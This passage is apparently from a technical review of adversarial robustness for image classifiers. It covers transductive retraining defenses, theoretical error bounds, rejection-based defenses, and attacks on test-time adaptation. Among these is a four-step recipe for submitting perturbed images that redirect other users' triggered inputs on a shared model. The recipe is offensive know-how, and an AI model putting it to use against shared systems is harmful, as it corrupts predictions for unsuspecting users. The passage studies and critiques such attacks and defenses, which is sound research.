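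So the benefit seems to come from hiding the final weights. Retraining then amounts to a randomized ensemble with unlimited members, each adversarially trained and used only once. If the test images don't matter, the defender could train the networks in advance and use one per batch, with the same total computation but without the wait. In the ResNet-20 test by Dbouk and Shanbhag, choosing at random among five independently trained networks gained less than 4 points, but their attacker knew all five, while the attacker here has to guess from samples.

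Ten simulated networks may be too few. A better test would increase the number until accuracy stops falling, and add methods designed to make perturbations transfer. The 51.6% is the only later figure in this comparison, and the two papers share several authors, so the gain still needs to be tested with an independent attack. Both teams also score only a single submission. If an attacker can see the labels and resubmit before the defender retrains, the weights become less secret.

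### What theory promises

There are theoretical reasons to think that learning from the attacked batch could help. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, study a defender who chooses any classifier that meets two conditions:

- It labels the training images correctly, together with everything within distance ε of them.
- It gives a single label to everything within ε of each submitted test image, whatever that label is.

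Every clean image lies within ε of its attacked version, so the second condition forces the classifier to give both the same label. A mistake on an attacked image is then also a mistake on the clean one, and ordinary learning theory limits those. With as many test images as training images, and probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$\frac{d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is 1.5%. The number of images needed grows in proportion to $d$, whereas the best known general bound for a classifier fixed in advance grows exponentially with $d$. Both growth rates are upper bounds, so the true difference could be smaller.

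The attacker is weaker in the transductive game because it must commit to a whole batch of perturbed images, all of which the defender sees. Against a fixed classifier, the attacker can choose a perturbation for whichever image counts. The transductive defender also only has to avoid making many mistakes, so a few successful attacks don't violate the bound.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that some classifier has no errors at a budget of 2ε, which is 16/255 for the usual CIFAR-10 test. The budget is doubled because an attacked image can already be ε from the clean one, and the classifier must be constant within another ε of the attacked image. Without a perfect classifier, the bound on the error becomes twice the best possible error at 2ε plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows. If the best classifier fails on half the images at 16/255, the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing.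 The theorem also assumes a test set as large as the training set, but a defense that updates on 128 images at a time has far fewer test images to learn from.

### Combining retraining with rejection

Palumbo and colleagues weaken the assumption by letting the defender reject images close to a decision boundary. Suppose the attack budget is 9 levels, with the clean image at 0 on a line and its attacked version at 9. Suppose also that the classifier gives the right label to everything within 3 levels of the point at 3, which covers the line from 0 to 6. The defense accepts the attacked image only if everything within 3 levels of it, including the point at 6, has the same label. The point at 6 has the right label, so an accepted image must have it too.

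This argument requires a perfect classifier at a budget of only 6 levels, two thirds of ε, compared with 18 levels without rejection. But the defender sees only the attacked image and doesn't know where the clean one is. To be safe, the defender needs a classifier that is constant within the full 9 levels around the attacked image. Such a classifier may not exist, and the theorem guarantees a reliable answer only if the search for one succeeds.

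Their practical version, TLDR, adversarially trains a network on the training and test images. It then uses PGD to search within 2/255 of each test image for an input that the network labels differently, and rejects the image if it finds one. They report 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255.

That figure isn't comparable with the 66.6% they cite as the best result for ordinary classifiers, because it counts rejecting an altered image as a success. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, so their attack leaves an image unaltered when rejection seems likely. TLDR rejected 20.8% of the images and may have labeled as few as 53.1% correctly.

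Again, the test images account for only a small part of the improvement. A fixed adversarially trained network with rejection scored 63.4%. Fresh retraining with rejection but without the test images scored 72.5%, so the test images added only 1.4 points.

The attack has to account for both the learning and the rejection in the defense. GMSA with the ordinary loss left 85.3% accuracy, because it produced misclassified images that the defense rejected. The version that reduced accuracy to 73.9% also rewards wrong labels far from a decision boundary. But transferred AutoAttack examples, which ignore rejection, left 75.6%. An attack built for this defense should beat them by more than 1.7 points, so GMSA can probably be improved. Palumbo and colleagues find it reassuring that their score doesn't exceed a theoretical limit of 79%, based on work by Tramèr. A score above the limit would have shown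 that the evaluation was faulty, but one below it can still overstate the defense's robustness.

### When a few inputs change the answers to others

Many systems use *test-time adaptation*, which updates a model on batches of incoming images so that it copes with new cameras, weather or drawing styles. If several users share the model, an attacker can submit images that change the answers other users receive. Tong Wu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023).

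An attacker can affect other images in the batch through normalization layers, among other ways. These layers subtract a feature's batch average and divide by its spread. If an attacker controls 20% of the batch and raises the feature by 2.5 standard deviations in those images, the average rises by half a standard deviation. After normalization, the feature appears about that much lower in every other image.

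Earlier targeted attacks pushed whole classes toward one label, which an operator might notice from the sudden frequency of that label. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, redirect only images that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small patch on a photographed object. The attacker has the original model but doesn't know the adaptation method and can't see or edit other users' submissions. The attack rehearses on the attacker's own images:

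1. Divide them at random into stand-ins for the victims, supporting images and ordinary images.
2. Add the trigger to the victims and learnable perturbations to the supporting images.
3. Adjust the perturbations so that the model gives the victims the target label, while its predictions for the ordinary images stay close to what they would have been.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, then submit the perturbed images to the shared system.

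The two goals in step 3 conflicted in 99.9% of the iterations, so the method gives priority to the target label. Nguyen and Nguyen report a success rate of around 90% on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The usual robust accuracy would not reflect this attack, because it includes errors only on images that the attacker submitted.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) proposes SAFER, a defense for models that adapt to a stream of test inputs containing adversarial examples. SAFER makes four randomly altered copies of each image, discards whichever of the five versions agrees least with the rest, and combines the predictions for the other four. The adaptation method then learns from the combined prediction. Koziak and Guo tested SAFER on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using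 adversarial examples made on a separate model with a perturbation limit of 8/255. When every image was attacked, Tent, a common adaptation method, had 27.8% accuracy alone and 79.8% with SAFER. Tent with JPEG compression instead of SAFER had 75.8%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on SAFER's particular design.

Their results for half-attacked streams give a rough measure of how much the images affect one another. On photographs, a network without adaptation correctly classified 95.0% of clean images and 59.3% of attacked ones. These figures average about 77.2%, and it scored 77.4% on an even mixture. Tent's figures were 95.9% and 40.8%, which average 68.4%, but it scored only 60.5% on the mixture. Mixing the images therefore lowered Tent's accuracy by about 8 points on photographs and 5 on sketches, but hardly at all on paintings. These are averages over three runs that varied by several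 points, and the paper doesn't report separate results for the clean and attacked halves, which would show directly whether attacked images harm the others.

Koziak and Guo leave attacks that differentiate through the adaptation to future work. Their supplement tests an attack that accounts for the random copies, but only on the paintings. PGD with one random draw per step reduced accuracy to between 13% and 18%, and eight draws reduced it to 6% or 7%, compared with 1% or 2% for Tent alone. They give the starting accuracy as 80% to 84%, although the same transfer attack left about 73% in their other tests. The PGD attack doesn't account for the update, which GMSA could do by simulating it, so SAFER's accuracy against a fully informed attacker may be even lower.
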